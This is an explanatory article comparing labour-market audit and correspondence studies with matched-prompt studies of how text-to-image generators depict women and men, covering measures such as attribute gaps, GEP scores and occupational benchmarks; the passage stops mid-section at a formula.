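# Matched prompts and audit studies: measuring how image generators depict women and men

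## How audit studies work and how image generators produce pictures

An audit study is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. Researchers send people who are matched except for one protected attribute, such as sex or race, to the same decision-maker and compare the responses. In a correspondence study, a type of audit done in writing, they send applications from fictitious people instead. Social scientists have used these designs for decades, mostly to study employers, landlords and sellers.

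A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. To study whether these programs depict women and men differently, researchers use a method much like a correspondence study. They write matched prompts, identical except for the gender word ("a woman riding a bike", "a man riding a bike"), generate many pictures from each, and compare what is in them. Whether this measures the same sort of thing as an audit depends on how audit studies and image generators work.

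### Why economists stopped relying on wage data

If women earn less than men, employers may be paying them less for the same work, or the two groups may differ in schooling, experience or line of work. Economists first tried to tell these apart with regressions, equations that predict a person's wage from measured characteristics. Neumark (2016), in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination*, sets out the standard version, with race as the example. For men (M) and women (W), the researcher fits one equation per group and splits the gap in average log wages like this:

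gap = X_M(β_M − β₀) + X_W(β₀ − β_W) + (X_M − X_W)β₀

X_M and X_W are the groups' average characteristics, β_M and β_W are the rewards each group gets for them, and β₀ is the reward that would apply without discrimination. The last term is the part of the gap that comes from differences in characteristics. The first two terms add up to the "unexplained" gap, which researchers interpret as discrimination.

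In an invented example, experience is the only characteristic. Men average 10 years and women 8, and each year adds 0.03 to a man's log wage and 0.02 to a woman's, so the gap is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. If the men's rate is the fair one, the difference in experience explains 0.06 of the gap and leaves 0.08 unexplained. If the women's rate is the fair one, it explains 0.04 and leaves 0.10. Even in this simple example, the estimate of discrimination depends on a pay structure that nobody has observed.

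The bigger problem is what X leaves out. An employer sees things about a worker that no survey records, and if those things are correlated with sex, the regression will show a gap even if the employer ignored sex. Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, call it "a hopeless task" to observe everything the decision-maker observes. Adding more controls can also hide discrimination. Suppose women know which industries treat them badly and avoid them. A researcher who compares men and women within the same industry may then find no gap, because discrimination has already affected which industries women work in.

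### An audit: waiters and waitresses in Philadelphia

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) describes how researchers running an audit create an artificial pool of applicants in which the groups should not differ on average. They use this pool instead of trying to measure everything about real workers.

Neumark, Bank and Van Nort (1996), in *Sex Discrimination in Restaurant Hiring*, did this for waiting staff. They sorted 65 Philadelphia restaurants into high-, medium- and low-price groups. Two male and two female college students applied in person, one man and one woman at each restaurant, and the researchers compared who got an interview and who got a job offer.

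Neumark and colleagues' 1995 working paper reports 130 applications, which led to 54 interviews and 39 offers. Men received 11 of the 13 offers from high-price restaurants, and women received 8 of the 10 from low-price restaurants. In the published estimates, a woman's chance of an offer at a high-price restaurant was about 40 percentage points lower than a man's, and her chance of an interview was about 35 points lower. The working paper's estimates of these gaps were somewhat larger, at 50 and 40 points.

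Waiting staff earn more at expensive restaurants, so the pattern matters for pay as well as for who works where. It would have been easy to miss in the combined totals, because the gaps at high- and low-price restaurants run in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Men received 13 offers across the two groups and women received 10.

The weak point of the design is the testers. An audit with two men and two women compares four particular people as well as the two sexes, and coaching cannot make a man and a woman identical in everything an employer might notice. Testers also know what the study is for. In one set of audits, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a cold reception may unintentionally cause one. Live testers are also expensive, so most audits use few of them, and one badly matched pair can account for the result.

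### A correspondence study: Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Audit studies that use written applications avoid most of the problems of sending testers in person. Testers can differ in manner or handshake, and knowing what the researcher hopes to find can affect how they behave. With résumés, researchers can send the same text under different names. Résumés are also cheap to send, so a study can include thousands of them.

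Most later work is modeled on Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), whose *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* studied race rather than sex. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago so that no job seeker's résumé would appear in their own city. They then sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool.

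Bertrand and Mullainathan used names to signal race. From the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, they picked names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name to check that the public perceived it the same way, and dropped names that failed the check. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively African-American by frequency, but many people do not perceive them that way.

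The researchers went through the Sunday job advertisements in *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* from July 2001 into 2002, covering sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They left out any that told applicants to phone or come in person. They normally sent four résumés to each advertiser, two of higher and two of lower quality, and randomly assigned an African-American name to one résumé in each quality pair and a White name to the other. They sent most of the résumés by fax and listed phone numbers that led to voicemail. They then measured callbacks, meaning phone messages or e-mails inviting the applicant to interview.

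Résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names (2,435 résumés in each group), a gap of 3.2 percentage points. That is about one callback per 10 applications for White names and one per 15 for African-American names. White names got 50 percent more callbacks, which means African-American names got a third fewer. People often misstate this result. For example, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, wrongly describe it as "about 50% less likely".

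The same data look rather different when counted by advertisement instead of by résumé. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88 percent of the advertisements, nearly always by calling nobody. They favoured the White applicants for 111 advertisements and the African-American applicants for 46. The evidence of discrimination is therefore the uneven split among these 157 advertisements, out of more than 1,300.

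Correspondence studies have found less discrimination by sex. Bertrand and Duflo's review describes discrimination against women at the callback stage as "much less apparent in general", and which sex is favored depends on the job, as it did in the restaurants. A Swedish study of about ten occupations found that women got slightly more callbacks overall, with a small and statistically insignificant advantage for men in male-dominated work. An Australian study of waiting, data-entry, customer-service and sales jobs found 1.28 callbacks for women for each one for men.

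Audits that use written applications have their own limitations. A callback doesn't always lead to a job offer. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as an offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback. A name may also suggest social class as well as race, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained their result. A gap in callbacks doesn't reveal the motive, because an employer who dislikes a group and an employer who guesses at its average productivity can produce the same numbers. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that even perfectly matched applications can mislead if employers think one group varies more than the other in characteristics the application leaves out.

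### From a prompt and a seed to a picture

Most of the generators studied in research on gender are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise, which looks like static, that its developers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it until an image is left. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open generator. Stable Diffusion works in four steps.

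1. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A random-number generator fills a small grid with noise. The seed is the number that starts this generator, so the same seed always gives the same noise.
3. A neural network removes some of the noise, then some more, over a few dozen rounds. In each round a mechanism called cross-attention feeds in the encoded prompt, which steers the emerging picture towards the description.
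4. A decoder expands the cleaned-up grid into a full-size image. The grid is a compressed form of the picture, and working on it saves a great deal of computation.

With the model and its settings fixed, an image depends only on the prompt and the seed. Repeating both produces the same picture. Changing only the seed produces a different one, because "a woman riding a bike" leaves nearly every detail open, including the street, the weather, her age, her clothes, and whether she has a helmet. The prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, and the starting noise determines which of them appears.

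This is why a single image reveals very little about a generator. A prompt can produce a distribution of images, and an audit estimates the share that have a given feature. If 620 seeds out of 1,000 produce a cyclist with a helmet, the helmet share for that prompt is about 62 percent. The number of images needed for a reliable estimate is a statistical question, but one per prompt is certainly not enough.

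Seeds affect a picture's colour and composition as well as its details. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,024 seeds and 22,512 prompts on two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the faster SDXL Turbo, which produced about 46 million images. A classifier trained to identify the seed from the picture was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Some seeds kept producing greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, and others produced borders or a large white sky. For a given seed, the position and size of the main object stayed much the same when the researchers changed an adjective in the prompt. Switching seeds partway through the noise removal in Stable Diffusion had no visible effect, so the seed's influence comes from the starting noise.

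In a study of gender, a researcher who runs both matched prompts on the same seed may get two pictures with similar layouts, which allows a closer comparison. But a researcher who uses only a few seeds may be measuring the quirks of those seeds. Both generators in the experiment are old by the standards of 2026, and seeds may have less influence on newer ones. Some generators do not use diffusion and instead build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. They select each piece partly by chance, so one prompt still gives many pictures.

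### Two directions of gender bias

Gender bias in these pictures can mean two different things. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, distinguish them by the direction of influence.

In context-to-gender bias, the scene affects which gender appears. Researchers use a neutral prompt, which mentions a person without stating gender, such as "a photo of a software developer", and count how many figures look like women and how many like men. Wu and colleagues define this bias as a departure from equal probabilities for the two. Most of the studies they list are of this kind, and these consistently find that generators produce men more often for professions.

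In gender-to-context bias, the stated gender affects the rest of the picture. The prompt specifies a woman or a man, and the researcher looks at the clothes, the objects and the background. In an early example, *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) combined "A woman" and "A man" with 16 contexts, such as "sitting at a table" and "riding a horse", and had people check the pictures for 15 attributes, including a suit, a dress, boots and a hat. For each attribute, they subtracted the share of the men's pictures that showed it from the share of the women's pictures that did.

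Only the second direction resembles an audit. In an audit, the researcher sets the protected attribute and observes how the other party responds, and "A woman" in a prompt plays the same role as a female name on a résumé. With a neutral prompt, the researcher doesn't set gender, so gender is an outcome. The nearest equivalent in labour economics is counting the women on a firm's staff, which can be well worth knowing but is not an audit.

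A headcount needs an outside standard, and the choice of standard is debatable. Researchers have used both an even split between women and men and the actual proportion of women in an occupation, such as software development. Matched prompts need no outside standard because the researcher compares the women's pictures with the men's. The researcher also doesn't have to decide a figure's gender by its looks, which Zhang and colleagues consider fundamentally inappropriate. But matched prompts give no reason to think that the two sets of pictures should match. Zhang and colleagues write "difference" rather than "bias" because they do not assume that every attribute should be equally common in both.

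### The parts side by side

| | Correspondence study | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what responds | An employer | A generator |
| What the researcher sends | An application | A prompt |
| What differs | The name, as a signal of sex or race | The gender word |
| What stays the same | The quality of the résumé, on average or exactly | The rest of the prompt, and the seed if the researcher fixes it |
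| Response | A callback or none | The content of an image |
| Why responses vary | Employers differ from one another | Seeds differ from one another |
| Result | A difference between callback rates | A difference between shares of images |

The row on variation fits less well than some of the others. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 advertisements, normally with four résumés each, and learned about a labour market. Running a prompt on 1,300 seeds samples one generator 1,300 times. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, offer a closer parallel. They use correspondence experiments to detect discrimination by individual employers, testing whether one employer's propensity to contact applicants depends on race or sex. That propensity is very similar to a generator's helmet share. A generator is much easier to test this way, because an employer would notice a thousand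 similar résumés.

The response row fits worst. A callback is a single yes-or-no outcome that every applicant wants. A picture has any number of features, so the researcher has to choose which to count, and for most of them, such as boots, it is hard to tell which group has come off worse. The gender word also differs from the name on an application, because an employer can fairly be expected to ignore whether the applicant is Emily or Greg, while a generator that ignored the word "woman" would be failing to follow the prompt.

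### How algorithm research came to use the word "audit"

Vecchione and colleagues trace audits to activists in the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that was still legal and that they could fight only by persuasion. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large in-person audits of how sellers and landlords treated Black home-seekers, and the results influenced federal policy. By the 2000s many applications for jobs and housing had moved online, which made in-person testing less practical and helped correspondence studies become the more common method.

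Audit studies needed little change to work on software. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), which discusses a talk by Christian Sandvig, one of the field's early figures, dates the first papers on algorithm audits to about ten years earlier and links them to the older social-science experiments. The "sock puppet" audit, in which a program poses as a user of a website, is the closest to those experiments. The researcher varies the invented user's traits and records what the site shows, which is essentially a correspondence study done online.

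Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including accuracy tests, code inspections, and projects in which volunteers hand over records of what a platform showed them. Many of these studies don't vary anything, so they aren't experiments, as an audit in the economists' sense must be. Zhang and colleagues, who use "Auditing" in their title, have a fair claim to the word in that stricter sense. A count of how many generated chief executives look like men would not meet the economists' definition, although it might well be called an audit.

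## What a pair of matched prompts measures

A researcher compares the two sets of images from a pair of matched prompts one attribute at a time. The attribute gap is the share of images from the woman prompt that show an attribute, minus the share from the man prompt. If 12 percent of the images from the woman prompt and 30 percent of those from the man prompt show a tie, the gap for ties is −0.18. A positive gap means the attribute is more common in the images from the woman prompt.

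### An average over prompts and seeds

Researchers seldom rely on one pair. They attach "a woman" and "a man" to a list of contexts, such as "riding a bike" or "sitting at a table", and run every prompt on several seeds. Let x(g, c, s) equal 1 if the picture from gender word g, context c and seed s shows the attribute, and 0 if it does not. With C contexts and S seeds per prompt:

share(g) = [sum of x(g, c, s) over all contexts and seeds] / (C × S)

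attribute gap = share(woman) − share(man)

Seeds are random, so adding more of them brings the estimate closer to the generator's long-run behaviour. Adding more contexts doesn't have the same effect, because the researcher picks them and the gap is an average over that particular list.

An average gap across contexts can hide opposite gaps within them. Suppose a researcher counts hats in two contexts, with 100 seeds for each prompt. On horseback, 70 of the women and 50 of the men wear a hat. At a table, 10 of the women and 30 of the men do. The gaps are +0.20 and −0.20, so the overall gap is zero, although the gender word made a difference in both contexts. Combining the expensive and cheap Philadelphia restaurants has a similar effect.

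If both prompts use the same seeds, the gap can also be calculated pair by pair. A pair scores +1 if only the woman's picture shows the attribute, −1 if only the man's does, and 0 otherwise. The average score equals the attribute gap. A gap of 0.05 in 1,000 pairs could come from 50 pairs in which only the woman wears a hat and none in which only the man does, or from 300 and 250 such pairs. In the second case, the gender word affects hats in more than half of the pairs, but the gap is still small because most of the differences cancel out.

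The formula works with a single picture per prompt if there are enough contexts. The dataset *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) includes 128 Midjourney portraits, one of a woman and one of a man in each of 64 occupations. A difference in how often the women and men wear glasses or smile could be informative across all 64 occupations, but for any single occupation it would be based on only two pictures.

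### Why a tie is not a callback

A callback gap is also one rate minus another, but a callback is a benefit that an employer grants or withholds. When Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points, the group with the lower rate was clearly worse off. Fair treatment would clearly have meant equal callback rates, because the résumés were equally good on average.

A tie is neither a benefit nor a penalty, so it is hard to say that a woman drawn without one has missed out on anything. The sign of the gap also depends on whether the researcher counts pictures with a tie or pictures without one. Counting those without a tie changes the gap from −0.18 to +0.18, and neither count is the more natural choice. A researcher could also count missing callbacks, but it would still be clear that the applicants wanted callbacks.

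A gap of zero isn't an obvious target either. Zhang and colleagues had no figures for how often real women and men wear each item of clothing, so they could not tell whether the generators exaggerated real differences. An attribute gap describes a generator, but judging the generator requires a further argument. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" only where the researcher has declared a target. Under these definitions an attribute gap measures bias, a word that Zhang and colleagues avoided.

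Some differences are more harmful than a difference in who wears a tie. If a generator tends to undress women and not men, most people would say it treats women worse.

### GEP: fifteen attributes in sixteen contexts

Zhang and colleagues combined many attribute gaps into one score, GEP (gender presentation differences). They took 15 items of clothing from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, choosing ones that were common, easy to see and not tied to a particular setting. They took the 16 contexts from captions in COCO, a large collection of photographs.

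Two gender words and 16 contexts make 32 prompts. Each generator produced five images per prompt, or 160 in total, with 80 for "A woman" and 80 for "A man". For every image and every item, three paid annotators answered a question such as "Do you see a person in a dress?", and the majority answer counted.

This gives 15 attribute gaps, v₁ to v₁₅, which Zhang and colleagues call the GEP vector. The GEP score is their average size, ignoring signs:

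GEP = (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₅|) / 15

For Stable Diffusion, the largest gaps were −0.16 for suits, −0.14 for both shirts and slacks, +0.09 for dresses and −0.09 for jeans. The absolute values of all 15 gaps add up to 1.00, so their average, the score, is 0.07.

Ignoring the signs of the gaps keeps opposite gaps from cancelling, but it also hides their direction. Most of Stable Diffusion's gaps were negative, meaning that the item appeared more often in pictures of men. The average item appeared in 12 percent of the men's pictures and 7 percent of the women's. Perhaps the women wore more clothes that were not on the list, such as blouses or leggings. Whatever the reason, a different list of clothes would have produced a different score.

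Two generators with similar scores may also have gaps in opposite directions. DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, put jeans on women more often than on men (+0.10), and Stable Diffusion did the reverse (−0.09). With 80 pictures per gender word, each gap is a rough estimate, and chance alone pushes an average of absolute values above zero. Small differences between scores therefore mean little.

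### Leaving the attribute out, and asking for it

The numbers above come from what Zhang and colleagues call the neutral setting. The name is confusing because these prompts do state a gender. "Neutral" here means that they don't specify clothes. For example, "A man sitting at a table" gives the person's gender without describing his clothes.

In the explicit setting, the prompt names the item, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard". Combining two gender words, 15 items and 16 contexts gives 480 prompts, from which each generator made 2,400 pictures. Annotators checked each picture only for the item in its prompt, so each share is again calculated from 80 pictures. The third generator, CogView2, was an open model that builds pictures piece by piece.

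| Generator | GEP, neutral | GEP, explicit | Dress drawn when requested (women / men) | Gap for requested ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 65% / 1% | −0.19 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 99% / 11% | −0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 91% / 28% | −0.35 |

When prompts asked for an item directly, the gap between women and men grew for most items. The worst failures were men in dresses. DALL-E 2 drew a dress in 79 of the 80 pictures where the prompt asked for one on a woman, but in about 9 of the 80 where it asked for one on a man. CogView2 and Stable Diffusion also did poorly at drawing women in ties.

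The neutral gap compares how often a generator adds an item to images of women and men when the prompt doesn't mention it, and the explicit gap compares how reliably it includes the item when asked. The two gaps can have opposite signs. Stable Diffusion drew gloves slightly more often on men when the prompt didn't mention them (−0.04), but more often on women when it did (+0.09).

The explicit setting is more like a correspondence study because it has a wanted outcome. Someone who types "a man in a dress" wants a dress in the picture, so a fairly natural target is equal success, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity. When the generator fails, though, the user loses out, not the man in the picture, who doesn't exist. In hiring, the applicant is both the person described and the person who misses the interview.

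Image generators also fail to follow some prompts about bodies. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports how well people thought pictures matched prompts such as "A woman with narrow lips" and "A man with deep wrinkles". The women in the example pictures arguably had fuller lips than the prompt asked for, and some of the men had no visible wrinkles. Ratings differed significantly by gender. Compared with what the researchers had expected, people rated pictures of women with supposedly unattractive features as better matches and pictures of men with such features as worse matches.

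### How a weak generator gets a good score

CogView2 has the lowest neutral score in the table, but this is not good news, because its pictures are worse. In the neutral setting, it got 23.5 on CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, compared with 26.3 for DALL-E 2 and 26.5 for Stable Diffusion.

Most of CogView2's gaps had to be small, because a gap can't be larger than the larger of the two shares, and annotators found the average item in only 6 percent of its neutral pictures, for women and men alike. Suppose a generator puts ties on 40 percent of men and on no women, but draws so badly that annotators recognize only one tie in five. The measured gap shrinks from −0.40 to −0.08, and it would be zero if they recognized none.

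In the explicit setting, a generator also scores lower if it is good at drawing the requested item. One that always draws the item has a share of 100 percent for both women and men, so there is no gap. DALL-E 2 came close to this for jeans, shorts and suits, with at least 97 percent for both women and men. Dresses account for about half of its explicit score, and the other 14 items have an average gap of 0.06. CogView2 had a small explicit gap for slippers (0.03) because it rarely drew them. They appeared on 6 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men who were supposed to be wearing them.

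A small gap may mean that a generator treats the two prompts alike, or that it can hardly draw the item at all. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting GEP alongside a measure of how well the pictures match their prompts. The raw shares are even more useful, because a generator that draws the item in 6 percent of pictures for one prompt and 4 percent for the other has the same gap as one that draws it in 99 and 97 percent.

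### Adding a third prompt

Matched prompts compare women with men. Adding a third prompt that leaves gender out shows which of the two the unmarked version resembles. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small scale, comparing suits, shirts, ties and glasses in 20 Stable Diffusion pictures each of a lawyer, a female lawyer and a male lawyer. Compared with the pictures from the unmarked prompt, those of male lawyers had a GEP score of 0.13 and those of female lawyers had a score of 0.35.

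*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) used about 73,000 triplets of neutral, feminine and masculine prompts. For most triplets, the researchers took a caption that mentioned a "person" or "people" from one of four image datasets and replaced that word with "woman" or "man", or the plural. For another 811, they added "female" or "male" to a sentence about a profession that ChatGPT had written. They ran the prompts on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same seed within each triplet.

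The researchers used image-recognition networks to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They compared pictures by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, on the triplets from one caption dataset, the average similarity using a network called DINO was 0.581 between neutral and masculine pictures and 0.545 between neutral and feminine ones. Other measures, including one of pixel structure, showed the same pattern. The neutral pictures were closer to the masculine ones in every dataset and every version, and in a check with one caption and 1,000 seeds.

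The differences are small but always have the same sign. Their meaning is less clear, because a similarity score for a whole image can't separate the figure from the scene around it. If "person" usually produces someone who looks like a man, neutral pictures will resemble the men's pictures for that reason alone.

Wu and colleagues trace the pattern to the text encoder, because the encoded neutral prompts were already closer to the masculine ones before image generation began. In version 1.4, the encoded neutral prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.931 to the masculine prompts and 0.909 to the feminine ones. In version 2.0, which uses a different encoder, the two similarities were nearly equal, at 0.982 and 0.980, but the difference between the pictures was no smaller. Cosine similarities from two encoders aren't strictly comparable, so these figures don't refute the explanation, but the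 later stages of generation may well contribute a good deal.

### Objects that the prompt did not mention

Wu and colleagues also ran software that detects objects in the pictures. For each object they computed a bias score, which, with equal numbers of feminine and masculine prompts, is:

bias score = count in men's pictures / (count in men's pictures + count in women's pictures)

An object scores 1 if it appeared only in the men's pictures, 0 if it appeared only in the women's, and 0.5 if it was equally common in both. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, on prompts from the Flickr30k photo captions, bow ties and fedoras scored 1 and veils scored 0. "Baseball team" scored 0.91, "golfer" 0.86, "child" 0.31, "salad" 0.22 and "family" 0.11. The score for "family" means that the software detected families about eight times as often in the women's pictures as in the men's.

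The bias score is a ratio, so it can look alarming even when the attribute gap is tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of each sex, and an object appears at most once in any picture. If it appears in 3 of the men's pictures and 1 of the women's, the bias score is 0.75 and the attribute gap is −0.002. If it appears in 600 and 200, the bias score is still 0.75, but the gap is −0.40. Wu and colleagues left out rare objects, which removes the most extreme cases, but a score of 0.11 still doesn't show whether families were common or rare in the pictures.

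Wu and colleagues' most useful finding came from sorting the objects by their relation to the prompt. In one example, the prompt is about young women having a picnic at the park. It doesn't name a basket, but the cross-attention mechanism links the basket in the picture to the word "picnic". The grass is also unnamed, and the mechanism doesn't link it to any word in the prompt. Both kinds of unnamed object differed significantly by gender in every dataset. In most datasets, the objects that the prompt did name showed no significant difference.

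Wu and colleagues conclude that users can reduce gender disparities by specifying more of the objects they want. That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that gaps mostly grew when the prompt named the item. The results probably differ because the two teams asked for different things. Wu and colleagues used ordinary captions, which tend to mention umbrellas, guitars and dogs, and generators can easily depict either sex with a guitar. Zhang and colleagues asked for every garment on both sexes, including combinations that captions seldom describe. Naming an object probably helps unless the object is strongly tied to one gender, which is when users would most want the help. A test that finds no significant difference also doesn't show that there is none.

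In *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, Mannering (2023) used deliberately vague prompts, such as "A man holding an item" or "Things owned by a woman", so that the generator had to choose the object. Mannering filled 50 templates with each of four gender words (man, woman, boy and girl) and made five images per prompt with each of two generators, for 1,000 images per generator.

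Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 500 pictures for the male prompts and 500 for the female ones. An object detector found 38 ties in the male set and 5 in the female set, 7 handbags against 25, and 9 bicycles against none. The gap for ties is about −0.07 if no picture contained more than one. Bowls, cups and bottles were more common in the female set, with 21 in total against 6 in the male set, and Mannering wonders whether the generator more often places women in domestic scenes. Counts this small are weak evidence for that.

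Mannering then compared the generators by the p-value of a chi-squared test, treating a higher p-value as less bias. Stable Diffusion got 0.000009, and a small model called DALL·E mini got 0.042. The weak-generator problem affects this comparison too, because many of the objects in DALL·E mini's pictures were so unclear that the detector missed them. A test with fewer objects to count gives a higher p-value even if the underlying proportions are the same. Mannering mentions the low count as one possible explanation. Ties were the only objects DALL·E mini drew both recognizably and often, and their split of 33 to 5 was as lopsided as Stable Diffusion's.

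### What newer generators do

The generators in these studies date from 2021 and 2022, and better ones have since replaced them. The studies' scores record how early generators behaved, so they don't show whether a 2026 generator can depict a man in a dress.

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested more recent generators, but on products instead of people. One prompt read "car for women, one product only, no people". Other versions said "men", named no group, or specified an age group or ethnicity. They generated 20 pictures per prompt for eight products, including laptops, sofas and toasters. They used OpenAI's GPT Image-1, Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and the older Stable Diffusion XL.

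A product's colour can take many values, which a single yes-or-no share can't capture, so Choi and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two sets of pictures have the same mix of values and 1 when they have no value in common. One measure of car body type reached 1 between men and women, because cars for men were mostly sedans and those for women were compacts or hatchbacks. All 20 of FLUX.2 Pro's laptops for women were rose gold. GPT Image-1's toasters were silver by default and light pink in 90 percent of the pictures for women. Choi and colleagues later tried Nano Banana 2, a Google generator from 2026, and all 20 of its laptops for women were also rose gold.

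In these prompts, the gender word instead describes a customer. A human designer given the brief "laptop for women" might also feel obliged to change something. Choi and colleagues accept that real preferences may differ, but they object to the uniformity, since plenty of women would choose another colour.

The default products were somewhat closer to the men's versions than to the women's, with an average divergence of 0.266 from the men's and 0.295 from the women's. This was true of four of the five generators and agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for pictures of people. The exception was FLUX.2 Pro, whose defaults were closer to the women's versions. Two of the generators also showed the same behavior as CogView2. Stable Diffusion XL and Imagen 4 seemed the least stereotyped, partly because they often failed to follow the prompt. People or more than one product appeared in 56 percent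 of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 22 percent of Imagen 4's.

Choi and colleagues also tried adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas. On three generators, this reduced the divergence between groups by 31 percent on average. With GPT Image-1, however, the cars for men and for women converged on nearly the same design, and the pictures within each group became more alike. Judged by an attribute gap, this would be a success, because the gap only compares two averages. It would be small whether a generator drew a wide range of cars for everyone or the same car every time.

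Other recent studies count sexual content, which makes it easier to say whether women or men are depicted worse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of the matched one-word prompts "woman" and "man" on the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a website where people share modified image generators. The researchers used the same seed each time. The women were mostly nude, and the men were often in professional clothes. The ten results aren't independent, because most of these models derive from two versions of Stable Diffusion, which showed the same bias less strongly.

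*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines one way such a gap can grow. Developers use reward models, programs that score pictures for quality or appeal, to tune generators and select their output. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the starting noise in three small open generators to raise a picture's score. With the reward model PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between pictures, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The prompts had no sexual content; a typical one described a person holding a cellphone.

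*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers of this kind tend to flag pictures of women more readily than pictures of men, which would inflate a simple attribute gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare each picture with its own earlier version, so an error that is the same size in both cancels out, but an error that grows as the person pictured wears less clothing would not.

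## Prompts that leave gender unstated, and requests that go against the default

Most studies of gender in generated pictures count the women and men that neutral prompts produce, such as "a photo of a nurse". *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that six open generators all depicted nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men.

An audit compares two rates, one for each sex. Counting the women and men in images from a neutral prompt gives only one rate, so it isn't an audit, and the researcher needs a benchmark from outside the experiment to compare it with.

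### Equal shares or the workforce

Smith and colleagues call the two usual benchmarks "demographic parity", meaning equal shares of women and men, and "proportional representation", meaning shares that match real figures such as employment statistics.

Whether a generator appears to show too many or too few women can depend on the benchmark. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment statistics. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew women in about 55 of 100 pictures of teachers. That is five percentage points above an equal share, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of that size. But it is 19 points below the actual share of women among teachers, which is 74 percent in the statistics.

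The three older versions drew too few women as pilots by the equal-shares yardstick, but not when compared with the real workforce. Women appeared in 12 to 20 percent of their pictures of pilots, while 9 percent of real pilots are women. For scientists, both yardsticks lead to the same conclusion.

| Job and generator | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce | Gap from equal shares | Gap from the workforce |
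|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, newest version | 55% | 74% | +5 | −19 |
| Pilot, three older versions | 12–20% | 9% | −38 to −30 | +3 to +11 |
| Scientist, all four versions | 1–18% | 48% | −49 to −32 | −47 to −30 |

The workforce figure also depends on which jobs are grouped under a title. Gupta and Brown used 46 percent women for "cleaner", a weighted average of janitors (about 29 percent) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). A generator that drew 46 percent women would match neither group. "Scientist" has the same problem, since about 20 percent of physicists and 75 percent of psychologists are women.

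The country used for comparison also matters. *BAFIS* (2026) compares generators with German employment statistics and finds no exaggeration overall, whereas earlier researchers found it using American statistics. The generators also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice of statistics. Still, a company that sells one generator in both countries can't match both workforces with the same pictures.

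### Two million pictures of everyday life

Jobs are a convenient subject because governments count how many women and men do them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also tested other subjects. Its 3,217 gender-neutral prompts covered 1,405 activities that American crowdworkers had reported doing, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Typical prompts were "a person who is mowing the lawn" and "a person and a pillow". Each prompt had five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague".

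Five open generators, two from the Flux family and three recent versions of Stable Diffusion, made 40 pictures for each version of every prompt, or 3,217,000 in all. Software located the people in each picture and cropped the image around each one. A second program classified the perceived gender of each cropped figure, so that a kitchen or car in the background wouldn't influence the result.

The researchers discarded pictures that had no person, no figure of recognizable gender, or both a man and a woman. That left 2,293,295. They also dropped a prompt for any generator that had fewer than 100 usable pictures out of 200. For each remaining prompt they calculated:

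women's share = pictures of women / (pictures of women + pictures of men)

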